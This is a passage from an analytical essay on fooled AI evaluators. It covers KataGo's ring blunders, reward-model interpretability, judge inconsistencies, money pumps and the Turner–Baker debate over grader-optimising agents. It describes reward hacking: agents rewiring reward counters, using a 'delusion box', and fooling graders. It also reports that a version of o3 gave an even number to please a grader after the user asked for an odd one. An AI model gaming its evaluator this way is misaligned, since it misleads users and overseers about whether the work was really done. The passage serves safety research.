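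Each layer of the network has 256 channels, and each channel holds one number for every point on the board. At layer 26, a little over halfway through, two or three channels differed across the whole board between the closed and the broken ring. The same channels stood out when the researchers compared the original network with a version trained on rings, using the same board for both. The difference between closed and broken rings was weaker when the ring was in no danger, and it disappeared when the ring was already broken and the change to the board did not affect it. These channels therefore respond to closed rings, not to just any small change.

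The error may start before layer 26. Wang and colleagues say that the channels there may not be the root cause, because the original and retrained networks had similar activity only up to about layer 11. Their activity then drifted apart, and the difference grew sharply around layer 21.

KataGo's value estimate and its move probabilities both depend on these shared layers, so the error enters before the part of the network that computes only the value. This favours misperception, but not decisively, because a shared layer can also encode an estimate of who is winning. The channels at layer 26 look more like such an estimate than a count of liberties. They differ everywhere, not mainly around the ring as a count should, and their sign depends on whose turn it is. They may encode a wrong estimate that results from an error in an earlier layer.

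A direct test would be to copy the activity of the suspect channels from the broken-ring board to the closed-ring board and check whether KataGo's evaluation recovers. Wang and colleagues suggested intervening on these channels, but no later study of the ring fault seems to have done so. *Inside the mind of a superhuman Go model* studies the internals of Leela Zero, but it is about ladders rather than rings.

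The network also seems to ignore the rule against repeating a position, which decides the gift attack. When Wu changed that rule, the network's predictions in gift-attack positions stayed the same. The rule rarely matters, and the same arrangement of stones is usually harmless, so Wu's best guess is that the network overgeneralised from the harmless cases. The network's outputs can't show whether its middle layers still represent the rule.

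### Editing the location of the cheese

Researchers have tested a small network that moves a mouse through a maze towards cheese, using the kind of intervention that is missing for KataGo. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023) identifies 11 channels that seem to track where the cheese is. When the researchers edited one of them to indicate a different square, the mouse tended to go to that square, although it held no cheese.

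The researchers measured how reliably the mouse took the path to a chosen square, on a scale where 1 means it was certain to. In mazes of 13 by 13 squares, editing one channel gave an average of 0.647, and editing all 11 gave 0.695. Moving the real cheese worked even better, so the network must have other ways of tracking cheese that they hadn't found.

The edited mouse would take the same walk whether the altered signal meant "the cheese is here" or "go here". On the first, more natural reading, the mouse is still looking for cheese but is mistaken about where it is. The network then has a separable factual part, like the classifier in the panda-feeding agent, and an error there leaves the goal unchanged. But in a network that only chooses moves, one signal may have both meanings, as the food call of Millikan's hen does. The two meanings would differ in their effects only if the network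 also used the location for something else, such as answering a question about it.

### Looking for a factual layer in reward models

Reward models start out as language models, which often represent facts that their outputs get wrong. *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) reviews studies in which a probe, a small classifier trained on a model's internal activity, could recover the truth even though the model had stated something false. In the paper's own experiments, some models' answers collapsed to a single verdict during reinforcement learning, but a fixed probe still picked up differences that the answers no longer showed. The paper also cites a study in which a probe for the relevant kind of task could tell honest code from code that exploited the tests, while probes for deception in general did much worse. A reward model might similarly still represent the difference between gibberish and a good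 story without using it in the score.

Nadaf (2026), in *reward-lens*, split the scores of two reward models into contributions from each layer. This is possible because the score is w·h plus a constant, and each layer adds something to h. In a Skywork model, the gap between a preferred and a rejected answer reached half its final size about 90% of the way through the network. In ArmoRM, which combines 19 separate objectives, this happened between 64% and 78% of the way through, depending on the kind of comparison.

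The late rise in the Skywork model suggests a long descriptive stage followed by a short scoring stage, but a second experiment complicates this interpretation. Nadaf swapped the activity of one component at a time between the preferred and the rejected answer. On one pair, the last component contributed 5.6 points to the score, but swapping it had almost no effect, while swapping a component in the first layer changed the score by about 30 points. Over three pairs, the average rank correlation between a component's contribution and the effect of swapping it was −0.26 for the Skywork model and close to zero for ArmoRM.

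Nadaf attributes the mismatch to redundancy, since other paths can compensate for a late component but nothing can replace what the first layers supply. Redundancy can't easily explain the result for the last component, which has no later layers to compensate for it. That component may add a similar amount to both answers, so that a swap changes little. The large effect in the first layer doesn't show that valuation happens there. Swapping activity there changes much of the information about the words that the rest of the network receives, so the score would change whatever the first layer does.

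Nadaf also looked for directions in the network's activity that correspond to qualities of an answer. Adding the direction for agreement raised the Skywork model's score by about one point per unit. If that direction represents how far an answer agrees with the user, the model rewards agreement itself, which would be a misvaluation when the user is wrong. However, the directions for confidence and hedging, which are nearly opposites, also raised the score, by 0.77 and 0.71 points per unit. The directions therefore probably share something besides the qualities they are named after. For all six qualities tested, the effect was close to 2.9 times the direction's alignment with w, so the intervention added little information beyond that alignment.

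Sparse autoencoders aim for a finer description. They re-express a network's activity as a combination of a few features from a very large set, in the hope that each feature has a single meaning. *SAFER* (2025) uses one to identify safety-related features in an existing reward model. *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) builds one into the reward model, so that each score can be traced to a small number of features. A related design, in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026), computes the reward as

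θ₁Φ₁ + θ₂Φ₂ + θ₃Φ₃ + …

where θ₁ measures how active the first factor is, Φ₁ is its weight, and no number can be negative.

This formula looks like a description followed by a valuation, but one factor responds most strongly to an exchange in which a model refuses to tell a user how to blow up a balloon. The refusal came from the rejected answers in the training data, yet the factor can't lower the refusal's score, because no weight is negative. If the factor raises the score, the network may have represented the question correctly and rewarded a needless refusal. Or it may have represented "blow up" as a reference to explosives, in which case it misread the question but applied a reasonable standard. Labelling the factor "refusal" doesn't show which explanation is right.

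None of this shows that an ordinary reward model has a factual layer separate from a scoring layer. The last step always turns a list of numbers into a score, but those numbers may already reflect judgements of quality. Designers can build in a division between features and weights, but that is weak evidence that networks without a built-in division separate them in the same way.

### Preferences from before the reward training

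Another approach is to find out when a preference arose. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) had ten reward models each score every token in their vocabulary as an answer to the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The vocabulary has about 256,000 tokens in models built on Google's Gemma and 128,000 in those built on Meta's Llama.

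Two reward models from the same developer scored words quite differently. The one built on Gemma gave its highest scores to words like "love" and "wonder", while the one built on Llama gave them to words like "freedom". The Gemma model's lowest scores went mostly to slurs and words for violence, and the Llama model's went mostly to fragments of code. The Llama model also gave "homosexuals" its second-lowest score. The researchers suspect that words for minority groups appear disproportionately in the unsafe or rejected answers in the training data. The low score could mean either that a network trained on such data represents the word correctly but devalues it, or that it fails to distinguish an ordinary mention from abuse.

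Most of the models also gave higher scores to more common English words. After adjusting for how positive or negative each word was, the researchers still found this effect in eight of the ten models when the question was about the worst thing ever, but in only two when it was about the best. Word frequency is very useful for predicting text but has little to do with whether a word is a good answer, so the researchers suspected that the underlying language models were influencing the scores.

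*Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) provides stronger evidence for this. For positive questions, reward models built on Llama ranked words about achievement higher than Gemma-based ones did, while the Gemma-based ones ranked words about relationships higher. Before any reward training, the original language models showed the same difference in the probabilities they gave these words. The difference was also surprisingly durable when the researchers trained new reward models on identical preference data.

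They also treated the difference between two language models as an evaluator in its own right. If Gemma gives a word probability p and Llama gives it q, the word's score is

½(p + q)(log q − log p)

The first factor keeps very unlikely tokens from dominating. If p is one in a trillion and q is one in a billion, the difference in logarithms is 6.9, but the score is only about 0.000000003. For the question about the greatest thing ever, "Freedom" had the highest score and "Love" the lowest, apart from a formatting symbol. "Freedom" scored above "Love" in all 21 pairings of Llama and Gemma models that the researchers compared.

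These results trace the preference to an earlier stage of training but do not locate it in a particular layer. They still matter for the localisation test because, in these models, some of the values were present in the language model before preference training. The description of text that the reward model inherits is therefore not neutral.

### When the adversarial feature is real

An adversarial input may also exploit something the network learned correctly. Andrew Ilyas and colleagues argued this for image classifiers in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019). They slightly changed each training photograph so that an existing network would give it a randomly chosen label, then recorded that label as correct. A photograph that still looked like a dog might now have the label "cat", so to a person the photographs seemed mislabelled.

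A new network trained on these photographs did far better than chance on ordinary photographs with their true labels. Since the new labels were random, only the tiny changes connected them to the photographs. The patterns in those changes must therefore also occur in real photographs of cats and help to identify cats, even though people can't see the patterns.

If the feature is real, the network's response to it is reasonable in one sense, but the label "cat" is still false because it is judged by which animal the photograph shows. The network has detected a genuine sign of cats that someone planted in the photograph. Pietroski's kimu are in the same position when they follow the red flag into a crowd of snorf.

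An attacker could exploit a reward model in the same way by filling a worthless answer with patterns of words that tend to accompany good ones. The network might treat these patterns as evidence of quality or reward the patterns themselves, but in an ordinary reward model both would add to the same score, w·h.

Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, offer a rival explanation based on geometry. They started from images of random noise and adjusted each until a classifier assigned it to a chosen class with more than 90% confidence. They then estimated the number of independent directions in which these accepted images varied. For small colour pictures of 3,072 numbers each, real photographs of one class varied in about 10 directions, while the images that a standard network accepted varied in about 3,000.

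A region that extends in so many directions passes close to almost any image, so a small change can move a picture of a dog into the region for "cat". In a simplified model, the average squared distance from a random image to such a region fell from about 500 to about 50 as the region's dimension increased to the maximum. Across 18 real networks, those with lower-dimensional regions were harder to fool. Some of the measured spread presumably comes from the random starting images, but the network still classified images close to that noise as members of the class with high confidence.

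CLIP, a network that matches images to text, had a region for a meaningless string of letters with about as many dimensions as its region for "a photo of a bedroom". Real features alone can't easily explain this result, because no photographs could have taught CLIP what that string looks like. Both explanations can still be partly right, since a network may learn real but invisible features from photographs and also extrapolate wildly from them.

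An experiment like the one by Ilyas and colleagues could test which explanation accounts for the high scores that Zhang and colleagues' reward model gave to gibberish. One could train a new reward model only on pairs of gibberish texts, marking whichever the original model scored higher as preferred, and then test it on ordinary answers rated by people. If this training improved its rankings, the gibberish would contain real signs of quality that people can't see. If it made no difference, the high scores would more likely come from extrapolation to text that no rater had judged.

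## Whether a fooled evaluator is also incoherent

An evaluator can be badly wrong and still be coherent. In decision theory, an agent's preferences are incoherent if no ranking of the outcomes could fit all of its choices. If fooled evaluators were incoherent, it would be hard to say that they have the right goal and only misperceive the input, because they would have no definite goal.

### Cyclic preferences and the money pump

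The standard example of incoherent preferences is an agent that prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. No ranking fits these preferences, because the agent prefers another option to whichever one is ranked first. In *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022), the philosopher Johan Gustafsson explains how a trader could profit from this. The agent starts with A, trades it for C, then trades C for B. The trader now offers A back for a small fee, and the agent pays because it prefers A to B. It has A again but less money, and the trader can start another round. The book opens with a dean who charges a job candidate $20 for each swap among three contracts, or $60 a round.

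The agent might see this coming and refuse the first trade. But *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight* (Gustafsson and Rabinowicz, 2020) describes a pump that works even on agents who reason backwards from the last trade. The forum post *Money pump arguments assume memoryless agents* objects that the agent in these arguments judges each choice only by what it can still reach from there. An agent that remembered what it had given up, and refused to end up with less, could keep both its cyclic preferences and its money. Its preferences would still contradict each other, even if no one could exploit them.

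### Why a single score rules out cycles

A reward model gives each text one number. If V(A) > V(B) and V(B) > V(C), then V(A) > V(C), so the scores can't form a cycle. Suppose an agent will pay at most the increase in score for each swap. The most that a trader could charge for going from A to C to B and back to A is

(V(C) − V(A)) + (V(B) − V(C)) + (V(A) − V(B)) = 0

This holds however badly the evaluator is fooled. The reward model that Zhang and colleagues attacked ranked their gibberish above GPT-5's answers. That ranking is terrible but still a ranking, so an agent that followed it would trade a good story for gibberish and then refuse to trade back.

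A single score per answer would hide any cycle in the raters' preferences. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the odds that A beats B are exp(r(A) − r(B)), so the three odds around a loop always multiply to 1. If raters preferred A to B, B to C, and C to A by two to one each, the product would be 8, which no scores can reproduce. The best fit would give all three answers the same score. A reward model therefore avoids cycles because of its output format, and their absence is little evidence of what it has learned.

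A pairwise preference model reads two answers together and predicts which is better without scoring either alone, so it can give A a 90% chance of beating B, B a 90% chance of beating C, and C a 90% chance of beating A. The same is true of an AI judge that compares answers in pairs.

### Cycles in AI judges' verdicts

Three answers make three pairs, and without ties there are eight possible sets of verdicts. Two of these are cycles, so a judge that flipped a coin for every pair would produce a cycle 25% of the time.

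In *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025), Xu, Ruis and colleagues had two OpenAI models compare chatbots' answers to a standard set of instructions. They showed each pair in both orders and averaged the results. Across four trios of chatbots, GPT-4-Turbo's verdicts were intransitive on 4% to 8% of instructions, most often when the chatbots were about equally good. GPT-3.5-Turbo's were intransitive on 21% to 23%, close to the rate expected from coin-flipping. On more than 96% of instructions, the order of the answers changed at least one of GPT-3.5-Turbo's preferences. But some of GPT-4-Turbo's cycles occurred even where order made no difference. Averaged over all instructions, GPT-4-Turbo's verdicts contained no cycles among 20 chatbots.

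Later studies found similar rates. On long answers to questions, *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026) reports cycles in 4.7% of cases for GPT-4o, 12.2% for Llama-4 and 15.3% for Gemini-2.5. A low average can include a few very bad cases. In *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability*, Gupta and Kumar (2026) had four models compare eight summaries of each of 30 documents for coherence. Only 0.8% to 4.1% of the trios of summaries formed cycles, but depending on the judge, between a third and a half of the documents had at least one. On the worst document, one judge's verdicts formed cycles in 17 of the 56 trios, slightly more than the 14 expected from coin flips.

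Many of the recorded violations involve ties rather than strict cycles. *TrustJudge* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2025) tested sets of four or five answers and found violations in 15.22% of them when Llama-3.1-70B was the judge. Most involved ties, as when the judge rated A equal to B and B equal to C, but preferred A to C. The baseline method recorded a tie whenever the verdict changed with the order of the answers, so some of these ties reflected order effects. Combining the judge's probabilities from both orders reduced the violation rate to 4.40%. Mongin (2012) notes in *The Extended Money Pump Argument* that the classic money pump works only on strict cycles, and that the most interesting attempt to extend it needs a further principle about choices between lotteries.

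Order effects also dominate in Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025), *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* They gave 13 models 650 questions with six answers each and collected a verdict on all 15 pairs of answers in both orders, or 30 verdicts per question. On the harder set, where one model had written all six answers, the order changed Gemini-2.5-Pro's verdict in 25% of pairs and GPT-5-Chat's in 44%. Making the verdicts fit a consistent ranking would have required changing an average of 4.1 of the 30 for Gemini-2.5-Pro and 6.7 for GPT-5-Chat. Order-dependent pairs account for about 3.8 and 6.5 of these changes, since each pair needs at least one. That leaves very few changes to attribute to cycles, although a cycle that runs through an order-dependent pair might not add to the count.

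Feng and colleagues suspected that the judges were changing their criteria from pair to pair. When a judge wrote its criteria once per question and reused them for every pair, order effects fell by 16.1%, so shifting criteria explain only part of the problem. Human verdicts depended on the order in 33% of the harder pairs, but different people saw the two orders, so this figure includes ordinary disagreement between people.

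The remaining cycles could be random noise around a single ranking. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, tested this by asking seven open-weight models to compare every pair among 50 items many times. If noise alone caused the cycles, a model that usually chose A over B and B over C would choose A over C at least as reliably as it made either of the other choices. The models broke this rule more than noise could explain, even when the wording and order stayed fixed.

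A mixture of several coherent rankings often predicted the choices better. Suppose a model picks one of the rankings A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B at random for each choice. It then prefers A to B, B to C and C to A two-thirds of the time each, which forms a cycle even though no single ranking contains one. Chawla and colleagues use the mixture to describe behaviour and make no claim about the mechanism.

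Two of their four tasks had factual answers. The models broke the rule even when asked which of two cities has more people, although populations can't form a cycle. The contradiction in that task is between estimates of a fact, so it isn't evidence of what the model values. A cycle in a judge's verdicts on answers could come either from misreading the answers or from applying inconsistent standards.

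### One outcome under two labels

An evaluator that can't produce a cycle is still inconsistent if it gives different scores to two descriptions of the same outcome. Suppose an agent's evaluator gives a watch 3 points when it is labeled "used" and 5 when it is labeled "pre-owned", and the agent will pay up to one unit of money per point gained. The agent owns the watch, labeled "used". A trader offers to swap it for a "pre-owned" watch for a fee of 1. The agent expects to gain 5 − 3 − 1 = 1, so it accepts, as it would for any fee below 2, and gets its own watch back with a new label. The trader then restores the old label and repeats the offer. After ten rounds, the agent has paid 10 and owns the same watch with the same label.

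The score rises by 2 at each swap and falls by 2 at each relabelling, so the changes still add up to zero. The agent loses money because it pays for the rises, while the trader causes the falls without asking the agent. The scheme therefore works only if the trader controls the labels and the agent doesn't notice it is getting the same watch back.

The agent may be misinformed. It believes it is buying a better watch, and a dishonest dealer could cheat a customer with sensible preferences in the same way. A money pump is therefore evidence of bad preferences only if the agent knows what it is trading. One can test whether the agent is misinformed by telling it that both labels belong to the same watch. If it then stops paying, a false belief caused the earlier payments.

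If the agent keeps paying, its preferences may violate invariance, the principle that a preference between outcomes shouldn't depend on how they are described. But the agent might care about the label itself, so that "used" and "pre-owned" are different outcomes to it. Its preference is then odd but coherent, and it should be willing to pay up to 2 to stop the trader from restoring the old label. If it knowingly pays for the new label but would pay nothing to keep it, no ranking of outcomes fits its preferences, even one that counts the label as part of the outcome.

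These tests don't work on an ordinary reward model, because it scores one text at a time and can't use the information that two texts are equivalent. A larger system built around the model might recognise paraphrases and average their scores. If it does this whenever it recognises them, the system as a whole is better described as misinformed than as incoherent, although its evaluator remains inconsistent.

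In training, usually nobody switches the label back. A policy that discovers the favoured wording keeps using it, so the result is a lasting preference for certain phrases rather than an endless series of payments.

In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) found this kind of failure more often than cycles when twelve language models chose between investments. The models' rankings were almost perfectly consistent, but moving an option to a different place in the menu could change how strongly a model preferred it. This affected the choice only when the options were nearly equal.

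### Rewrites and contrasting instructions

Comparing an answer with a reworded version is one form of the redescription test. Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025) applied it to ten leading reward models in *reWordBench*. They took pairs of answers from the original RewardBench, where one answer is known to be better, and rewrote them in 28 ways meant to preserve the meaning or at least the ranking. The rewrites included paraphrases, typos, added quotation marks and renamed program variables. Most changed both answers in the same way, so a general penalty for typos, for example, shouldn't affect which answer ranks higher.

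Accuracy fell across the models, in some cases to well below the 50% expected from guessing. In the mathematics problems, the correct answers always gave the result in a box and the wrong ones gave it under a heading. Swapping the two formats reduced accuracy from above 95% to as low as 73%.

A reversed ranking is a more serious failure than a changed score. If a model ranks answer A above B in one wording and below it in another, no ranking of the underlying answers fits both results. The drop in accuracy understates how often rankings reverse, since some reversals correct an earlier mistake. However, some rewrites change the quality of an answer. One adds the comment "bad" after every line of a correct program and "good" after every line of a faulty one. The programs run as before, but a rater could reasonably mark them down for misleading comments.

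Wu and colleagues then trained a reward model to give an answer x and its paraphrase x′ similar scores. If s is the score that raters gave x, the loss is

(V(x) − s)² + α(V(x) − V(x′))²

where α sets the strength of the second term. On ordinary chat, rewriting reduced this model's accuracy from 90.5% to 82.6%, while a model trained without the second term fell from 93.6% to 78.3%. The benefit extended to rewrites that were not paraphrases. The training may have made the network represent the two versions more alike, or made it ignore the difference when scoring, so the improvement doesn't show which part was at fault.

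An evaluator that gave every text the same score would pass all such tests. An earlier benchmark, from *The Trickle-Down Impact of Reward (In-)Consistency on RLHF* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2024), checks for the opposite fault, failing to react when the meaning changes. It pairs similar instructions that need different answers, such as asking what RAM stands for and what ROM stands for. Given one instruction, reward models built on the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA scored the right answer above the other instruction's answer only 53.6% of the time. Given one answer, they scored it higher with the right instruction 49.4% of the time. Three of the researchers, voting by majority on 100 examples, reached 82.8% and 81.7%.

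The second comparison is not a fair test of the reward models. They are trained only on comparisons between answers to the same instruction, so their training doesn't determine how scores for different instructions should compare. The first result is a real failure, but it doesn't show incoherence, because a model that prefers the wrong expansion of RAM still has a ranking. It may not have detected the one letter that matters.

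### Beatable or incoherent

KataGo beats the best human players but loses to an attacker that a novice beat. This is a cycle in who beats whom, as in rock-paper-scissors, and no player needs cyclic preferences to be part of it. KataGo's value network does violate invariance, since adding meaningless stones can drastically change its estimate. This makes its forecast wrong but doesn't change the ranking of a win above a loss.

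An agent is beatable if an opponent can lead it into situations that it misjudges. Some ranking of outcomes, combined with its false beliefs, still explains everything it does, and correcting those beliefs would prevent the loss. An agent has incoherent preferences if its choices still conflict once it knows which options are the same and what each leads to. Fooling a reward model or a Go program does not establish that its preferences are incoherent, because neither attack shows what the system would choose if it were correctly informed.

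The moral dilemmas that Chawla and colleagues used come closer, because they have no factual answer and the descriptions are short. When asked which of two people a runaway car should hit, OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS 20B tended to choose hitting a male athlete over a male executive, and the executive over an old woman, but it strongly favoured hitting the old woman over the athlete. The model may be switching between several coherent rankings, in which case each choice makes sense by itself. But no single ranking would then describe its preferences, and a trader could still exploit it by repeating each offer until it accepts.

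## Whether an agent would exploit its own evaluator

An evaluator's errors can do damage even when no trader or opponent exploits them. If an agent uses the evaluator to choose its plans, its own planning may find plans that the evaluator overrates. Whether this happens depends on what the agent is aiming for when it plans, which researchers were debating before reward models became common.

### Maximising a signal or valuing a model

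An idealised reinforcement-learning agent picks the action with the highest expected reward, and the reward is a signal that reaches it from outside. Daniel Dewey argued in 2011 that this makes the signal itself the agent's goal, whatever its designers meant the signal to represent. Suppose the signal comes from a box that counts diamonds. If the agent expects more reward from rewiring the box, it will do so.

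Dewey's alternative was to give the agent a utility function that it applies to possible futures while planning. When this agent considers rewriting the function, it rates the resulting future with the function it has now, so the rewrite doesn't in itself raise the rating. If the designers aren't sure which utility function they want, the agent can hold several candidates and weight them by the evidence.

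This protects the function but not necessarily its inputs. Also in 2011, Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau imagined offering agents a "delusion box", which lets an agent replace its observations with any it chooses. A reward-maximising agent would show itself the maximum reward. An agent whose goal is to observe some state of affairs would show itself that state, and one whose goal is to predict its next observation would make its observations trivially predictable. Only the agent whose goal is to learn about the world would have no use for the box, because made-up observations would teach it nothing.

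Bill Hibbard proposed a remedy in 2012. The agent first infers a model of the world from its observations and then computes utility from the state of that model. The three designs choose the action a that maximises, respectively,

E[r | a]

E[U(o) | a]

E[U(s) | a]

where r is the reward signal, o is what the agent will observe and s is the state of the world that its model predicts. Suppose that digging would find three diamonds, and that someone offers the agent a screen to put over its camera showing a hundred. If the reward depends on the camera, the first two agents expect a score of 100 from the screen and take it. The third predicts a world that contains a screen and no diamonds, gives it zero, and starts digging.

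However, Hibbard acknowledged that the designers must write the utility function before the agent has learned its model, as a specification that will match some structure in that model. If "diamond" ends up matching a variable that also covers cut glass, the agent will still refuse the screen, but it will make glass. In the notation V(x) = v(f(x)), Hibbard's agent has no reason to corrupt x, but its planning can still exploit errors in f and v.

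### Agents that aim for a high grade

In 2022, AI safety researchers Alex Turner and Garrett Baker made an argument about those remaining errors. They considered designs with an actor that proposes plans and a grader that evaluates them. In their example, the designers want diamonds, so the grader estimates how many diamonds a plan will produce, and the actor looks for the plan p with the highest Grader(p).

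Suppose an actor searches for the plan that a grader will score highest, and the grader's score is its estimate of how many diamonds the plan would produce. An actor that does this perfectly cares about the estimate rather than the diamonds, so it would favour a plan that makes the grader return an enormous number without producing any diamonds. Such an agent is a grader-optimiser, meaning that the grader's output is the main or only thing it is trying to increase.

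The argument is about what a trained agent aims for, so it isn't an objection to using a grader in training. A chatbot trained on a reward model may never think about the reward model. The argument also isn't about tampering with the grader, since it applies even when the grader is a mathematical function or an imaginary one, such as the rating Albert Einstein would give a plan after thinking about it for a while.

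Turner and Baker illustrated the difference with a mother whose son misbehaves at school. In one version, she makes him care about working hard and behaving well, and they call him value-child. In the other, she makes him care about doing whatever she would evaluate as working hard and behaving well, and they call him evaluation-child. Each morning, evaluation-child uses a mental model of his mother to rate plans, then picks the one with the highest rating.

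At first the two boys behave alike. Then evaluation-child gets a little cleverer, and his model of his mother starts to reflect her crush on the gym teacher. Plans that involve being near the gym teacher get slightly higher ratings, so he spends a bit less time on work. Later he studies how the model produces its ratings and discovers that if he writes certain runes on a blackboard and tilts his head at 63 degrees, it returns ten million, while a good day at school gets an eight or a nine. Value-child has no reason to draw the runes, because drawing them isn't hard work.

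The late version of OpenAI's o3 acted like evaluation-child when it gave an even number to please a grader, after the user had asked for an odd one.

Planting flowers or moving one strawberry is a much simpler goal than satisfying human values, but Turner and Baker could see no way to write a grader for either task that a superintelligent actor searching over real-world plans couldn't exploit. This suggested to them that the difficulty comes from the design rather than the goal. Turner later estimated about a 95% chance that nobody will train a grader that is secure against an equally intelligent actor, and about a 90% chance even if the grader is reasonably smarter than the actor.

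The optimizer's curse is worst for an agent that searches every possible plan and picks the one with the highest rating. With ten available actions per step, there are 10²⁰ plans of only 20 steps. Turner and Baker considered a grader made of enhanced humans who deliberate for 5,000 years about each plan. They argued that some plan would scramble the judgement of anyone who studied it and make them give it a huge rating.

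Another of their examples amounts to a concession that caring about diamonds directly isn't enough to protect an agent. Suppose the agent has no separate grader, only a human-like diamond value that responds more strongly the more diamonds the agent expects. This value depends on the agent's learned concept of a diamond, and some inputs over-excite that concept, just as some over-excite an image classifier. A search over all plans would therefore settle on making whatever objects excite the concept most, and these probably wouldn't be diamonds. So the rest of the argument has to depend on how the agent searches.

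They also considered several patches. Capping the grade at 1 probably leaves many bad plans tied with the good ones at the top. Improving the grader along with the actor relies on judging a plan being easier than devising one, which is usually true but may not be when the plan's author knows how the grader works and wants only a high grade. One correspondent pointed out that a grader could not be fooled if it gave 1 to a single exact plan for sitting in a chair and chewing gum, and 0 to everything else. Turner agreed, and restricted the claim to plans that the designers couldn't have written down themselves.

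### Values that steer the search

In two sequels the same year, Turner argued that a capable agent could still be safe even if no learned evaluator is safe to maximise, because an agent's values don't have to be what it maximises. In this account, called shard theory, a value is a bundle of learned influences on decisions (shards), each active in certain situations. Someone who values candy might have one influence that makes them reach for candy when they see it, another that triggers a plan when they are hungry and candy is available, and a third that makes them salivate at the word.

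If the third is deleted, the person still values candy. If "flower" replaces "candy" throughout, they don't. The core concept therefore has to be roughly right, but a lot of the detail can change. But one large error anywhere can ruin a function that an agent maximises over all plans. Turner compared two people who are fanatical about diamonds, one preferring pink stones and the other white. If they became superintelligent, both would presumably fill the world with diamonds, whereas an agent aiming for high estimates of diamonds would not.

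An agent's values can also influence how it plans, because planning is itself something the agent does. Suppose a reflective agent values diamonds and could spend the next hour either improving its method of synthesis or searching for whatever plan its evaluator rates highest. It might predict that the search would probably end in a plan that merely fools its evaluator, which would mean fewer diamonds, and so work on synthesis. As a commenter described it, the agent already asks what would happen if it carried out plan X, and reflection adds the question of what would happen if it generated plans by method Y.

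Turner describes value-child's first morning at school with his new values. His friends are talking about the video game Fortnite, and he predicts that if he stays, he will daydream about it in math class. Since that conflicts with working hard, he finds an excuse to walk away. He noticed one threat to his work and dealt with it, without searching for the plan he would rate highest.

Value-child can still be fooled. A supporter of Turner's view, writing as tailcalled, suggested that the boy might read some popular neuroscience, conclude that surgery would cure his distractions, and ask a classmate to operate. Turner accepted that this could happen. One value can also lead an agent to misapply another, as when someone who likes luxury sees a golden laptop as a way to stimulate the economy. Turner claimed only that the agent isn't looking for such mistakes, so it should run into far fewer of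 them.

### Objections from Shah, Dai and Byrnes

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, observed that any AI that does useful things must act on strongly selected plans, however it works internally. The danger is that the plans are selected for something slightly different from what people want. This can happen because a grader-optimiser's grader doesn't match its designers' wishes, or because value-child's values differ from the ones his mother meant to give him. Shah asked why the mother wouldn't end up with "almost-value-child", who values challenging things that take hard work, enrols in harder and harder courses, and gets worse and worse grades.

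The same thing can happen to the diamond agent. If it once puts a picture of diamonds in front of its camera and the trainers mistakenly reward it, they may teach it to value pictures. Shah wasn't reassured by the idea that a realistic agent compares only two or three plans, because those plans aren't random and the process that generated them has already done most of the selecting.

Turner sketched value-child's planning as a short program. It starts with a plan to do nothing and repeatedly samples five possible changes, predicts the consequences of each, and adopts the first that the agent's diamond value rates as an improvement. Shah pointed out that this looked a lot like a grader-optimiser, which raises the question of why it doesn't count as optimising the output of a grader.

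Turner replied that the proposals would differ, because training an agent to get high ratings would make it good at thinking of ways to affect the rater, whereas training it to get diamonds would make it good at thinking about mining and synthesis. Shah accepted that, but noted that it makes the argument about the agent's training, which the original case had set aside. Turner also admitted to having no satisfactory definition of a grader-optimiser beyond examples. The advice to avoid grader-optimisers is hard to follow without a way to recognise them.

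Existing planners provide mixed evidence for Turner's view. *Disentangling Shard Theory into Atomic Claims* finds it plausible that simple reinforcement learning produces agents with no internal grader, but notes that MuZero, a DeepMind program that learns its own model of a game and plans with it, seems to search for actions with a high predicted value. KataGo's search works similarly, and the games with rings of stones showed that it tends to follow the value network's errors. Yet more search makes KataGo stronger in ordinary games, so searching with a flawed evaluator isn't always harmful. It helps that KataGo can propose only legal moves and that its search can check its estimates against finished games. The offline agents that Zhou and colleagues studied had no such check, and the actions they rated highest were among the worst.

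Wei Dai, who had argued in 2018 that human values have adversarial inputs, doubted that reflection offers much protection. He argued that people already plan roughly as Turner recommends, considering a few options and avoiding some lines of thought, and they still invent cults and crazy ideologies. Turner answered that most of these cases involve other people trying to persuade the victim. Dai agreed about some of them but thought that many come from people sincerely trying to answer hard questions for themselves.

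Dai then asked about scale. To match the competence of a whole society, an AI would presumably have to search about as much as a society does, and societies come across dangerous ideas quite often. An AI might come across more of them, particularly in situations unlike its training. Turner's position implies that the risk per thought should be low for an agent that is trying to avoid such ideas, but neither of them had an estimate. Dai hoped for a better understanding of what makes reasoning correct, so that an AI could safely consider any thought or at least know which ones to avoid.

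Dai also worried that an AI that chooses not to search for the best plan would be outcompeted by one that does search for it. Turner expected the opposite, because an agent that searches everything has to put effort into defending its evaluator against its own search.

Steven Byrnes, who studies how the brain might inform AI safety, objected that the AI decides which inputs count as adversarial. Suppose Byrnes wants diamonds, as he understands them, and tries to build an AI that wants them too. Turner's design yields an AI that wants diamonds as the AI understands them. If the two concepts differ, the AI may find something that counts as a diamond under its own concept but not under Byrnes's. Byrnes would see this as exploiting a loophole, while the AI would see it as a clever way to make lots of diamonds. A grader-optimiser produces the same kind of mismatch between Byrnes and the grader.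 On this view, Turner's account hides the conflict by leaving out the programmer, but doesn't remove it.

Byrnes added that graders can also tolerate damage. A grader that compares a plan with a billion graded patterns and averages the results would hardly change if it lost a few patterns. After talking with Byrnes, Turner attributed much of the disagreement to unclear writing and clarified that the argument was never aimed at every system that includes a grader. But this clarification doesn't answer the point about loopholes. Turner's argument gives the agent a reason to avoid what it would regard as being fooled, and the cut-glass agent wouldn't regard a warehouse full of glass as a mistake.

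### Whether the planner is an adversary

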